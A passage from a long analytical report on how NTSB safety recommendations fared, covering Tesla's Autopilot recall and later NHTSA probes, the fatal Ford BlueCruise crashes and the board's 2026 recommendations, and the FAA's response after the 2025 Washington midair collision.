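| Warnings were hard to notice | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y | Partly meets the request in H-17-42 for effective alerts |

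Closer monitoring just after activation would have been relevant at Delray Beach, where the driver switched Autopilot on less than ten seconds before the crash.

Tesla delivered the changes as a software update. About 90% of the cars had received it by the end of March 2024, and 98.8% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Most owners only had to accept the update. Cost and logistics therefore do not explain well why Tesla went six years without making these changes at the NTSB's request.

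### Twenty crashes after the update

NHTSA closed EA22-002 on 25 April 2024. Its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. On the same day, the agency opened RQ24-009, an inquiry into whether the recall had closed that gap.

NHTSA had already found 20 crashes of cars with the updated software. In nine of them, the front of the car hit something in its path. Six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering. None of the 20 caused a reported injury. All three kinds of crash were still possible after the update, but this doesn't show that the update failed, because NHTSA had no figure for how many crashes the more than 1.8 million updated cars would have had without it.

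The agency also had doubts about the update itself. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after activation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same crashes, including one to reduce crashes from aquaplaning, but had left them out of the recall. NHTSA can hold a manufacturer to a fix that is part of a recall, but a company can withdraw an ordinary update at any time.

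On 6 May 2024, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 17 requests, to be answered by 1 July. Among other things, it asked for the miles Tesla's cars had travelled with Autopilot on and off, by month before the recall and by week afterwards. The NTSB had wanted every manufacturer to report these figures under H-17-40. NHTSA could evidently demand them, but it did so from only one company for one investigation, and Tesla could ask it to keep the answer confidential.

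The letter also warned of daily fines for failing to answer fully and on time. This power to compel answers can matter even when the agency never imposes a fine. Tesla had left the NTSB's letter of September 2017 unanswered for at least four years without penalty, but it said in its recall report that it had cooperated fully with NHTSA's "extensive information requests".

NHTSA's power to compel has not produced a quick decision. RQ24-009 appears to still be open more than two and a half years after NHTSA began it, longer than the 28 months between the opening of PE21-020 and the recall. Meanwhile, drivers are using a remedy that NHTSA doubted within five months of its release.

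### What the recall left undone

The recall came six years and three months after the NTSB adopted H-17-41 and H-17-42, and it achieved part of H-17-42. Tesla made its warnings more prominent and penalised drivers who ignored them, but the recall report does not mention any new sensor. Cars with a cabin camera could monitor the driver's face. For cars without one, NHTSA's test with the camera covered suggests that the warnings started no earlier than before, and the system still relied on torque at the steering wheel.

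Tesla did not carry out H-17-41 at all, even though it had by then adopted the NTSB's narrower view of where Autopilot should be used. It wrote in the recall report that Autosteer "is designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", except when running with a separate feature for city streets. If Tesla had enforced that limit, Autopilot would not have worked at the junctions in Williston and Delray Beach, or on the highway in Warrenton.

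NHTSA listed the use of Autopilot off the highway as a problem and accepted closer monitoring of drivers as the remedy. It has not explained why it didn't insist that Tesla limit Autopilot to highways. It may have judged that a driver who is paying attention can use Autopilot safely on other roads, or that it wasn't worth losing the rest of the recall over a demand Tesla would fight in court. Its 2020 objection that no practical test could cover every manufacturer's system hardly applied here, since Tesla was the only manufacturer involved and had stated the limit itself.

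### Did the NTSB cause the recall?

The evidence that the NTSB influenced NHTSA is mainly the order of events and the similarity of their findings. NHTSA eventually did much of what the board had asked for in H-20-2, its request for a defect evaluation of Autopilot. In EA22-002, NHTSA also examined the questions that the board had accused it of neglecting in its first investigation, and reached conclusions close to the board's.

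However, NHTSA had rejected H-20-2 in June 2020, and it did not mention the NTSB in its reasons for upgrading the investigation in 2022 or in its closing documents in 2024. It attributed the investigation to a growing number of crashes into emergency vehicles. The 2022 document lists ten such crashes from the opening of the case, and six of them happened after the rejection. A new administration had also taken office in January 2021, and the Standing General Order then began to supply crash reports that NHTSA would previously have had trouble getting. Tesla's chronology of the recall also starts with NHTSA's investigation and omits the NTSB, but this is weaker evidence than NHTSA's omission because Tesla had little reason to credit an agency whose recommendations it had ignored.

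The NTSB probably made it easier for NHTSA to open the investigation and harder to close it without action. The board had published a detailed explanation of how drivers came to rely too much on Autopilot, and NHTSA would have had to answer it to find no defect a second time. But the same explanation was available in 2020, when NHTSA declined to act. More crashes, more data and possibly new leadership seem to have made the difference, and none of those came from the board. The record supports the conclusion that the NTSB was right early but that its work alone did not bring about the recall.

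### A jury, a state and Full Self-Driving

Courts could also impose costs on Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company one-third responsible for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019, and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The driver of a Model S on Autopilot was looking for a phone he had dropped when the car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. After the verdict, the company said it would appeal.

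The award was larger than the maximum civil penalty NHTSA could seek for a related series of reporting violations. A damages verdict changes what a manufacturer can expect to pay if it leaves a hazard in place, but it does not require the manufacturer to redesign anything, and this one came more than six years after the crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading customers about what its cars could do, and in December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the term "Autopilot" was deceptive. It threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days unless the company corrected its marketing. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension. The department's power over the licence brought about a change that Tesla had not made in the eight years since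 Hart's criticism.

NHTSA has also turned to Full Self-Driving, which handles city streets as well as highways. In October 2024 it began investigating crashes in sun glare, fog and other conditions that impair the car's cameras. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, which now covers roughly 3.2 million cars, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*.

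In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA (2026) found that the software either failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before impact. The software also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has been updating the part of the software that detects poor visibility, and NHTSA is examining which cars can receive the update and how well it works. As with Autopilot, the question is whether the driver is warned in time to act.

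In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road while using Full Self-Driving. It covered 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua story carried by Sina. In six of the reports, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Tesla updated the software the same week. Tesla had already put the system in millions of cars by the time NHTSA opened these investigations.

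### The 2026 crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Early reports suggested that the car had been using driver assistance. NHTSA, which had opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016, announced another on 22 June, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Transport Topics' *NTSB News Updates* shows that the NTSB had opened its own investigation by 24 June. The NTSB had taken far longer to open one after the Williston crash.

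The board published its preliminary report on 15 July. ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) reported that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached more than 70 mph. McClenagan's *Preliminary NTSB findings* (2026) noted that this agreed with what the Harris County authorities had found. KTBB drew the obvious conclusion in its headline, *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026).

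The headline may prove correct, but a preliminary report does not determine a cause. An override establishes who was controlling the speed, but not why the driver pressed the pedal or whether the car should have done more to prevent a full-throttle collision with a building. The Key Largo jury had assigned Tesla part of the blame even though the driver there was also pressing the accelerator. In Katy, the victim's family has sued both Tesla and the driver.

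The NTSB's early findings on the Katy crash favoured Tesla, and they carried more weight than the same claims would have coming from the company. Outsiders had been unable to check Tesla's account of the Mountain View crash in 2018. After the Katy crash, the NTSB, which has no stake in Tesla's reputation, released the central facts in less than four weeks. If it keeps to its usual timetable, the board will publish its final report between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

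## The 2024 Ford BlueCruise crashes and the 2026 report

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles eight days apart, and three people died. Both cars were in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. BlueCruise already had two safeguards of the kind the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other makers to adopt in 2017. The board had not sent Ford those recommendations because Ford made no Level 2 cars at the time. The hands-free mode runs only on limited-access highways that Ford has mapped and calls Blue Zones, and a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. Ford was a party to both investigations, and the NTSB adopted its report on the two crashes, HIR-26-02, on 31 March 2026.

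### San Antonio: a driver looking at the map

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V that was stationary in the centre lane. The Mach-E was doing 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and the NTSB found no sign that either the driver or the car had braked or steered to avoid the collision. The Honda's driver died.

His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is drunk. The board could not establish why he had stopped, but thought his drinking could have contributed. The road was lit, some of the Honda's lights were probably on, and the car was visible from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A woman driving ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda, although she did not remember seeing any lights on it.

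Police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford's driver. He was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told them. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention, and his lawyer declined an NTSB interview on his behalf. He had a second phone with an internet-based number. The board sent Google several subpoena requests for that phone's records, but two years after the crash Google had not provided any.

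### Philadelphia: alcohol, a phone and speed

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. It was doing 72.4 mph when it hit a Hyundai Elantra, whose driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius. The crash killed both men, one of whom was standing beside the cars while the other was getting out of his. As in San Antonio, the Ford's data showed no braking or evasive steering.

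The NTSB estimated that the Ford's 23-year-old driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. A blood test also found the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, but the board could not tell how recently she had used it. She was probably also looking at her phone. At her speed, the Elantra would have been in view for about five seconds, or less if the car ahead of her, which swerved around it, had blocked her view. At 45 mph, she would have had nearly eight seconds.

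For both crashes, the board's statement of probable cause begins with the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, the board attributed this to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and overreliance on the automation. It listed the Honda's position in the lane and the Ford's inability to detect it as contributing factors. In Philadelphia, the board cited alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, along with distraction and overreliance. It listed the driver's speed and Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed-limiting function with BlueCruise as contributing factors. The board criticised NHTSA and the driver-monitoring camera at length elsewhere in the report, but mentioned neither in the probable causes.

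### How a glance reset the timer

BlueCruise treats a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. It then shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver keeps looking away, the warnings become more insistent and the car eventually slows to about 6 mph or stops. But a 0.2-second glance at the road normally resets the five-second timer, so a driver could in principle look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five and never receive a warning.

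The camera system in the San Antonio car recorded where the driver looked during the last five seconds. At 74.7 mph, the car covered 33.4 metres each second, which gives the following distances.

| Where the driver looked | Duration | Distance travelled | Distance left to the Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds | 47 metres | 120 metres |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 13 metres | 107 metres |
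| Central screen | 1.6 seconds | 53 metres | 53 metres |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 13 metres | 40 metres |
| Central screen | 1.0 second | 33 metres | 7 metres |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 7 metres | 0 metres |

The car travelled about 134 metres while he looked at the screen and 33 metres while he looked at the road. Braking hard at 1 g, which the NTSB considers achievable for a car like this on a dry road, it would have needed about 57 metres to stop, plus the distance it covered before he reacted. By his second look at the road he was 53 metres from the Honda, so he could have slowed down or swerved but not stopped in time.

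When he first looked up, he was 120 metres away and had roughly his last chance to stop. The board cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which drivers took 1.5 to 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard after looking away. With that delay, he would have needed between 107 and 124 metres to stop. But he looked up for only 0.4 seconds. The software classed him as attentive for all five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

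The camera triggered warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road. It concluded that driver monitoring should add up short glances over a longer period.

That would measure distraction better, but it may not have prevented this crash. When the last warning sounded, the Honda was about 267 metres ahead, with a clear line of sight. The driver must have looked up, because the warnings did not escalate, yet three seconds later he was looking at the screen again. Another warning might have helped only if it had kept his eyes on the road for longer.

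### A phone that passed for the road

In the Philadelphia crash, the software classed the driver with high confidence as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. The one image the camera saved, from two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with her eyes open. She is holding a dark object that resembles a phone, apparently at the top of the steering wheel.

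NTSB investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E. They asked a test driver to look at markers on the windscreen and dashboard, and then at a phone held at the top of the wheel, both upright and sideways. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system recorded his gaze as "Front Windshield". When he looked at markers just below the windscreen, it correctly classed his gaze as off the road. The system measured the direction of his gaze well enough, but its camera faces the driver from the top of the steering column and can't see an object between the wheel and the windscreen, so it could not tell what he was looking at.

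In its 2017 Williston report, the board had criticised Tesla for inferring attention from a hand on the wheel. The board called Ford's camera, a more direct measure, an improvement over relying on steering-wheel torque alone. But recommendation H-17-42 had set no performance standard, so Ford's system would plausibly have satisfied it despite missing the distraction in both crashes.

### Stricter tests in Europe and by US insurers

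The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, already specifies how well driver monitoring must work. A car needs a system that tracks the driver's eyes to earn Euro NCAP's top rating. The NTSB compared the two Fords against Euro NCAP's October 2025 protocol, which is newer than the cars.

| Behaviour | The two Mach-Es | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
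| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detected when they total 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count of short looks | No such count; 0.2 seconds normally reset the five-second timer | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The San Antonio driver spent 14 to 20 seconds looking away, which exceeded Euro NCAP's ten-second limit. A system built to that standard still might not have warned him about his repeated glances, because the data do not rule out a two-second look at the road, which would have reset the count.

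Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but European Union law has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

In the United States, the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its own test in March 2024. The test checks how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it notices the driver holding a phone-shaped object, and whether a driver can fool it, for example by hanging a weight on the steering wheel. IIHS and Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems, although they rated some cars differently. BlueCruise's good ranking among Level 2 systems did not mean that it could detect the distractions in these two crashes.

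In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy credited the two organisations with filling a void left by the government. She complained that a car could still earn the US government's top five-star rating with no crash-prevention technology. She said she avoided lane-centring in her own Subaru because she knew she would get distracted.

### Why the cars did not brake

Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow for stationary vehicles at high speed. According to the NTSB, this applied above 65 mph to any vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the threshold as 62 mph. Ford wanted to avoid needless sudden braking, because at long distances the sensors can misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system, but did not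 mention this limit.

Both cars were travelling faster than 70 mph, so automatic emergency braking was the only system that might have stopped them. It required the highest confidence level, five on a scale of zero to five, from the combined radar and camera data. In Philadelphia, the system detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero. Ford told the board that it would not expect the industry's current systems to react to a stationary vehicle at night at that speed. The board agreed that both crashes were probably beyond the system's capabilities.

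Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, but near that speed the car could not be relied on to stop for a stationary vehicle. The driver had to notice one, just as Tesla drivers had to notice crossing trucks. Limiting BlueCruise to suitable roads, the approach of H-17-41, could not have prevented either crash, because both happened on highways Ford had approved for hands-free use.

A lower speed would have helped in Philadelphia. The car had Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, a function that adjusts the set speed to the posted limit. But drivers could use BlueCruise without it, or set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. The Ford was going 27 mph over, so the board inferred that the function was off. Even if it had been on, the function would have allowed 65 mph in the work zone at its most permissive setting.

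NHTSA has since set a standard for emergency braking. Its 2024 rule requires that by September 2029 most new cars be able to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least apply the brakes at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car able to stop from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the same distance while traveling at 74 mph. By one estimate, slowing from 74 to 39 mph before impact would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from 76% to less than 1%.

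### Crashes that Ford did not know about

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash 13 days later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an internet forum for Mach-E owners. It reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, and NHTSA told the NTSB. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company because a state police officer had asked the board whether it had experience with BlueCruise. The Standing General Order's reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of a crash, so late reports like these can still meet it.

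Both cars could send data to Ford wirelessly, a capability known as telematics, but no Ford system reported both a crash and whether BlueCruise was on. One data programme recorded whether BlueCruise was on, and another recorded the driver's gaze and warnings. Neither sent data that would identify a crash, such as airbag deployment. The first programme's data stopped five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and included nothing from the Philadelphia trip. A separate emergency-call function sent airbag data after the Philadelphia crash, but not whether BlueCruise was on.

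Ford's reports under the Standing General Order show how rarely its cars alerted it to a crash.

| How Ford learned of the crash | July 2021 to May 2024 | June 2024 to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or driver's representative | 7 | 9 |
| Owner's complaint to NHTSA | 1 | 1 |
| Telematics | 1 | 1 |
| NTSB inquiry | 1 | 0 |
| Ford's search of social media | 1 | 0 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 0 | 1 |
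| Ford's own testing | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 18 |

Even a count of two telematics reports overstates how many customers' cars sent. The earlier report came from a test of a developmental system, and the later one's description says that the driver told Ford about the crash.

Tesla reported 2,439 crashes from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of all Level 2 reports and roughly 70 times Ford's total. Telematics was the source for 83% of them. By NHTSA's count, one other maker reported 99 crashes, another 60, and the remaining 17 reported 31 or fewer each. Other manufacturers also offered Level 2 technology. A study of nine of them found that 54% of their 2023 models had lane-centring, which makes a Level 2 system when combined with adaptive cruise control.

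The board concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. It acknowledged that differences between systems might explain part of the gap, but thought the gap was too large for them to explain all of it. The gap therefore cannot show whether Teslas crash more often.

The investigators also had trouble finding out what had happened in the crashes they did know about. The main BlueCruise computer in the San Antonio car recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a loss of power, but the car's hazard lights were still flashing when police arrived. The Philadelphia car's computer saved only two seconds of data from before the impact, too little to show when the car ahead had swerved away. Ford had to extract and decrypt the data from both cars. The board wrote that without Ford's help, investigators could not even have established that BlueCruise was on.

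US rules do not require such recording. In 2024, NHTSA extended the period that crash recorders must cover from 5 to 20 seconds, but it did not require them to record data on automation. It had planned to consider that requirement, then dropped the project in 2025. Since July 2022, the European Union has required new models to record the status of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

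### Six new recommendations

The board sent its recommendations on 14 April 2026, in letters published together as NTSB (2026).

| Number | Recipient | What the NTSB asked for |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems on using safety functions together, keeping drivers engaged, reducing complacency and misuse, and setting maximum speeds |
| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify their maker automatically of crashes covered by the Standing General Order |
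| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to record whether the automation was available and engaged, what warnings it gave and any faults |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and times its warnings to minimise looking away |
| H-26-5 | Ford | Build the same three improvements to driver monitoring into new vehicles |
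| H-26-6 | Ford | In new vehicles, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit according to conditions |

H-26-5 is much more specific than H-17-42. Ford could not satisfy it just by showing that its cars have a camera. But the board set no numerical limits, such as Euro NCAP's three seconds, so Ford and the board could disagree about whether a given warning comes soon enough.

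The recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, not the Mach-Es already on the road. The part of H-26-6 about emergency braking would not have changed either crash, because both drivers had left the function on and it failed to detect the stationary vehicles. The board included this measure because drivers could turn off emergency braking, one of the system's few backups, while using BlueCruise.

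H-26-1 reflects a wider doubt about whether Level 2 systems make driving safer. The board cited Cicchino (2024) of IIHS, who found that Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. It also cited a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in which 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving. These differences suggest that a system's design, and perhaps its marketing, affects how much drivers trust it.

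### The verdicts on six older recommendations

In the same report, the NTSB closed six recommendations that it had issued after the Tesla crashes in Williston and Mountain View.

| Number | Year | Recipient | Request | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | 2017 | Department of Transportation | Define the data needed to understand an automated system's part in a crash | Closed, Unacceptable Action/Superseded |
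| H-17-39 | 2017 | NHTSA | Use those definitions for new cars and make the data available to investigators | Closed, Unacceptable Action/Superseded |
| H-17-40 | 2017 | NHTSA | Set a reporting format and require reports of incidents, crashes and miles driven with automation on | Closed, Unacceptable Action/Superseded |
| H-20-3 | 2020 | NHTSA | Develop standards for driver monitoring with SAE International | Closed, Acceptable Action/Superseded |
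| H-20-4 | 2020 | NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to meet those standards | Closed, Acceptable Action/Superseded |
| H-20-7 | 2020 | SAE International | Develop the standards with NHTSA | Closed, Unacceptable Action/No Response Received |

None of the six recommendations achieved everything the board had requested. NHTSA came closest on H-17-40, because the Standing General Order made companies report crashes. Yet the board rated its action on H-17-40 unacceptable. It rated NHTSA's action on H-20-3 and H-20-4 acceptable, crediting the agency for continuing research, even though there was still no US standard for driver monitoring. In July 2025, NHTSA had told the board that it had enough expertise to write standards by itself and that SAE showed little interest in the work. An "acceptable" rating can therefore mean that an agency is working on a problem, even if drivers have seen no benefit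 after six years.

H-26-3 replaced the three recommendations made in 2017, and H-26-4 replaced the two made to NHTSA in 2020. The board classified H-26-3 as "Open, Unacceptable Response" before NHTSA could answer it. H-26-4 began as "Open, Await Response". None of the new recommendations repeats the request in H-17-40 for miles driven with the automation on. If NHTSA carried out all the new recommendations, it would receive more complete crash reports but still could not calculate a crash rate.

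Other old recommendations remain open. More than eight years after the board asked manufacturers to improve driver monitoring (H-17-42), it still rates five of their responses acceptable and Tesla's unacceptable. It now rates NHTSA's response to its request to investigate Autopilot for defects (H-20-2) acceptable.

The report also repeated H-22-22, a 2022 recommendation that NHTSA require all new cars to have technology that stops or limits drunk driving. Congress, which unlike the board can compel action, had ordered the Department of Transportation to issue a rule on this by November 2024. NHTSA published an early request for comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000, but missed the legal deadline. It later expected to finish analysing the comments in November 2026 and gave no date for a rule.

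### Ford's response and NHTSA's investigations

Ford said that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", according to Shepardson's Reuters report on the board's meeting. It also pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the Mach-E drivers. This was the Philadelphia driver; the San Antonio driver showed no signs of intoxication. The board had taken two years to report on the first version of BlueCruise, and Ford had updated the software since the crashes. Homendy said the investigation had found that the crashes would still have happened with the newer version.

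At the same meeting, board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance, according to an earlier version of Shepardson's story. NHTSA replied that it would review the recommendations and had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

The NTSB asked all three recipients to reply within 90 days, by mid-July 2026. The Department of Transportation was legally required to respond for itself and NHTSA, but Ford was not required to respond. The board told Ford that it would treat a reply marked confidential as no reply, because it makes all such correspondence public.

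After learning of the two fatal crashes, NHTSA began investigating BlueCruise on 25 April 2024, the day it closed its Autopilot investigation and almost two years before the board made its recommendations. Ford had reported the Philadelphia crash only because the NTSB asked about it, so the board's inquiry helped alert the regulator.

In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. It had reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of other incidents involving Ford's Level 2 systems. Besides the fatal crashes, it found four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Many owners also complained that the cruise control failed to slow for a vehicle ahead, and that they had to brake hard or rely on the emergency braking.

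On 18 June 2025, the agency followed up with a letter that Ford was legally required to answer, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). NHTSA demanded the total miles driven with each version of BlueCruise engaged, the figure missing from the Standing General Order. Ford also had to justify the speed above which the system limits its braking, hand over internal documents about that decision, and list the kinds of misuse it had considered when designing the system. NHTSA also asked how well customers understood what BlueCruise could do. These questions overlap heavily with the NTSB's findings, but NHTSA can order a recall if the answers reveal a defect. Unlike H-26-5 and H-26-6, a recall would cover cars that Ford has already sold.

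## The 2025 Washington midair collision: the same investigators with a stronger regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has more control over its industry than NHTSA does. It approves aircraft designs, airlines and pilots before they fly, and it runs air traffic control. It can therefore turn an NTSB recommendation into a condition of flying. If the board struggled to get its car recommendations adopted mainly because the regulator was weak, its aviation recommendations should be adopted more often.

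### How often recipients do what the board asks

From 1967 to the end of 2025, the NTSB issued more than 15,700 recommendations and closed over 13,000. It counts 82% of the closed ones as implemented, which is about 10,700, or roughly two-thirds of all it issued, although some of the rest are too recent to judge.

A rate that covers almost 60 years changes little from year to year. AIN's *NTSB* (2007), a short news item, gave the same 82% nearly two decades ago. If recipients had refused every recommendation that the board closed in 2025, the rate would have dropped by less than one percentage point. The annual report's counts for 2025 alone are more informative.

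| Mode | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 17 | 8 | 68% |
| All other modes | 96 | 4 | 96% |
| Total | 113 | 12 | 90% |

Aviation did worse than the other modes combined. These figures don't suggest that a stronger regulator agrees more readily, though twenty-five closures are too few to prove much and the FAA may receive harder requests than other recipients. The NTSB's website gives lower totals for the same year, with 67 acceptable and 9 unacceptable, or 88% acceptable. Highway recommendations have not always fared badly. Of the 132 recommendations that the NTSB closed as implemented in 2010, 53 concerned aviation and 41 highways.

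*Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, analysed the 1,396 aviation recommendations the FAA had received since 2000. Nearly 25% had been closed as unacceptable or superseded. Of the 187 still open, about a third had responses that the board rated unacceptable, and 15 had been open for more than a decade.

The NTSB counts acceptable alternatives as adoption, and an easy request counts as much as a hard one. The board once asked the aircraft maker Embraer to tell pilots not to clip heavy chart binders above the steering control, where they could fall on it and send the plane off the runway. Embraer passed on the message, which counted as much as redesigning an aircraft would have. The yearly figures also count each recipient separately, so a single request sent to many organisations can produce many successes. Superseded recommendations appear in neither column of the table,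 so a request can go unmet for years and then get a new number without being counted as a refusal.

The rate also doesn't reflect how long recipients took to act. After an airliner lost its tail over New York in November 2001, killing 265 people, the board asked the FAA to change its design standards for rudder controls. The FAA published the rule in November 2022, according to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*. The board also repeated its request for safety management systems at charter and commuter operators in reports on seven fatal accidents, which killed 39 people, before the FAA required such systems. Small changes can also be slow. Firefighters in a 2008 helicopter crash struggled to undo their seat belts in stiff leather gloves, and the board closed its recommendation about the gloves in 2024.

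### The collision and the 50 recommendations

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. Both aircraft fell into the Potomac River, and all 67 people on board died. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reported that the helicopter was using a route the FAA had charted across the jet's approach path, with as little as 75 feet of vertical clearance. The FAA was supposed to review such routes every year but could not produce evidence that it had.

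The FAA acted quickly at first. It restricted helicopters near the airport in January, within days of the crash, according to its *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*. In February it temporarily stopped controllers there from relying on visual separation between helicopters and planes, in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by watching for them. On 7 March the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations about the helicopter route, and both agencies say the government acted on them immediately. The FAA runs the airspace, so it could close a route without writing a rule or making anyone buy equipment. It had imposed its first restrictions before the NTSB recommended anything, much as Uber stopped testing the day after the Tempe crash.

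The board finished its report on 27 January 2026, two days before the first anniversary of the collision. It took about half as long as the board's work on the Ford crashes. The report made 74 findings and 50 recommendations. In its letters of 17 February, the NTSB (2026) addressed 33 of the recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army. The probable cause included the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to manage the collision risk and an overloaded control tower. The NTSB told Congress that the cause also included the FAA's failure "to implement previous NTSB recommendations".

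The FAA's replies appeared on 18 May, the last day of the 90-day period. The agency told The Air Current that it had fully addressed seven of the recommendations and planned to do the same for more than half by the end of 2027. It wrote only that it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" many of the others. The Army agreed, at least in intent, with all but one of the eight recommendations addressed to it.

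In September the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA pointed to its progress on helicopter routes, which it had reviewed in four cities and was reviewing in six more. As of 7 December, 47 of the 50 recommendations were still open (Daleo, 2026, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*), but they were less than ten months old. The 11 unacceptable ratings are better evidence of resistance, and one of them concerned equipment that the board had wanted for 18 years.

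### ADS-B In: from a 2008 request to a 2026 bill

An aircraft with Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out broadcasts its position and speed. An aircraft with ADS-B In receives these broadcasts, and can show the other aircraft on a cockpit display and sound an alert. Since January 2020 the FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace, but not ADS-B In.

The NTSB began pressing for an ADS-B In requirement in February 2008, while the FAA was drafting the rule on ADS-B Out. The board made a narrower recommendation in 2021, after two sightseeing planes had collided near Ketchikan, Alaska. According to The Air Current, the FAA agreed that the systems improved safety but preferred to encourage voluntary use, because a rule could "take several years". The board called this response insufficient in 2022. Almost a year and a half later, the FAA answered that its existing requirements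 "adequately address the needs of aviation safety", and repeated this in 2024.

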